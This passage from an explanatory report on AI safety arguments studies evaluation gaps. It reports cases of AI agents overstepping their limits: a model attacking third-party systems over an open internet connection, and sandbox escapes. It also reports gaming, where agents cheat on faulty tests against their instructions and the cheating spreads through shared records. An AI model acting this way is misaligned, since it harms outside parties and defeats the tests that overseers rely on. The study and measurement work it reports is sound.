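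This search found no new incidents as severe as the four already known, and it found those four again. That is only weak evidence that the search works well, because a search that caught just 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. At 95 per cent confidence, the result therefore shows only that the search catches at least 47 per cent. Even this bound assumes that the four are a random sample, although Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

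The search is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain many more incidents like these. It is much weaker evidence against harm that doesn't involve the internet, because the first stage looked for web addresses. Other organisations also have to search their own records. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

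An author also can't treat the 481 million transcripts as 481 million clean trials and apply the rule of three. Most of them showed no sign of internet access, and a model's failure to attack outside systems isn't evidence of restraint if it couldn't reach them. The relevant figure is how often a model attacks a real system when it has an open connection and no legitimate way to finish its task. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its scope.

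It has since built a simulated version. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the simulation was set up to actively draw out bad behaviour. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The figures are better evidence that the newer models have improved than of how often they would cause harm in real use.

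### When agents see each other's work

Tests can also miss behaviour when they cover too small a unit. Developers often test one agent at a time, but agents in use increasingly work in teams and build on each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

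With one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated. The agents had the same weights, and therefore the same policy, in both settings, but testing them alone had not shown how they would behave in a team.

A forecast extrapolated from single agents could be badly wrong when agents can see each other's work. Suppose each of 16 agents has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating before it sees anyone else's work. Extrapolating from single agents would give about one cheat. But there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one agent cheats, and if the other 15 then see that cheat marked as accepted, about 14 of them will cheat too.

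Catching the first cheat doesn't reliably stop cheating from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent cheated, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

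These rates do not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, though 84 cases are too few to rule out a cheating rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

There are signs of similar spread outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents whose shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found. Such cases are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another group, whose agents would probably have found the messages about cheating only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.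 Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

### Responding to a surprise

After seeing behaviour outside the covered set, an author can widen the set, lower the stated confidence or restrict the system's use. Restricting use can come first because it doesn't require explaining the behaviour. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access and a day before it had identified the three incidents.

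The bound from the first section shows how the choices compare. Suppose that the largest chance of harm inside the covered set was 0.001 and the excluded probability was 0.01. A closely related model then does something the argument had excluded. With made-up but reasonable numbers, the options might be:

| Response | Largest chance of harm inside the set | Excluded probability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
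| Before the surprise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Keep the set and lower the confidence | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.101 |
| Widen the set to include the new behaviour | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Widen the set and restrict the use | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

If the model that the argument is about shows behaviour outside the assumed set, its policy is certainly outside that set. The excluded probability is then 1, and the old argument supports no useful bound. Lowering the confidence is not enough, so the author has to widen the set or change how the model is used until a new argument holds.

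In this example, the excluded probability after widening the set is 0.02, twice its original value, because the surprise also shows that the author's list was less complete than it seemed. Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents and is adapting its evaluations to include impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns. It still expects other gaps to remain, and its higher risk rating in August allowed for some of that doubt.

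The right response depends on which assumption failed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 milder incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. By that summer, an author could no longer argue that such behaviour was improbable enough to exclude because nobody had seen it.

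Faint warnings are easy to miss unless someone has decided beforehand what would count as a surprise. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. If Anthropic had set a limit in advance on how much worse a model could score, it would at least have known whether this drop called for more tests before release.
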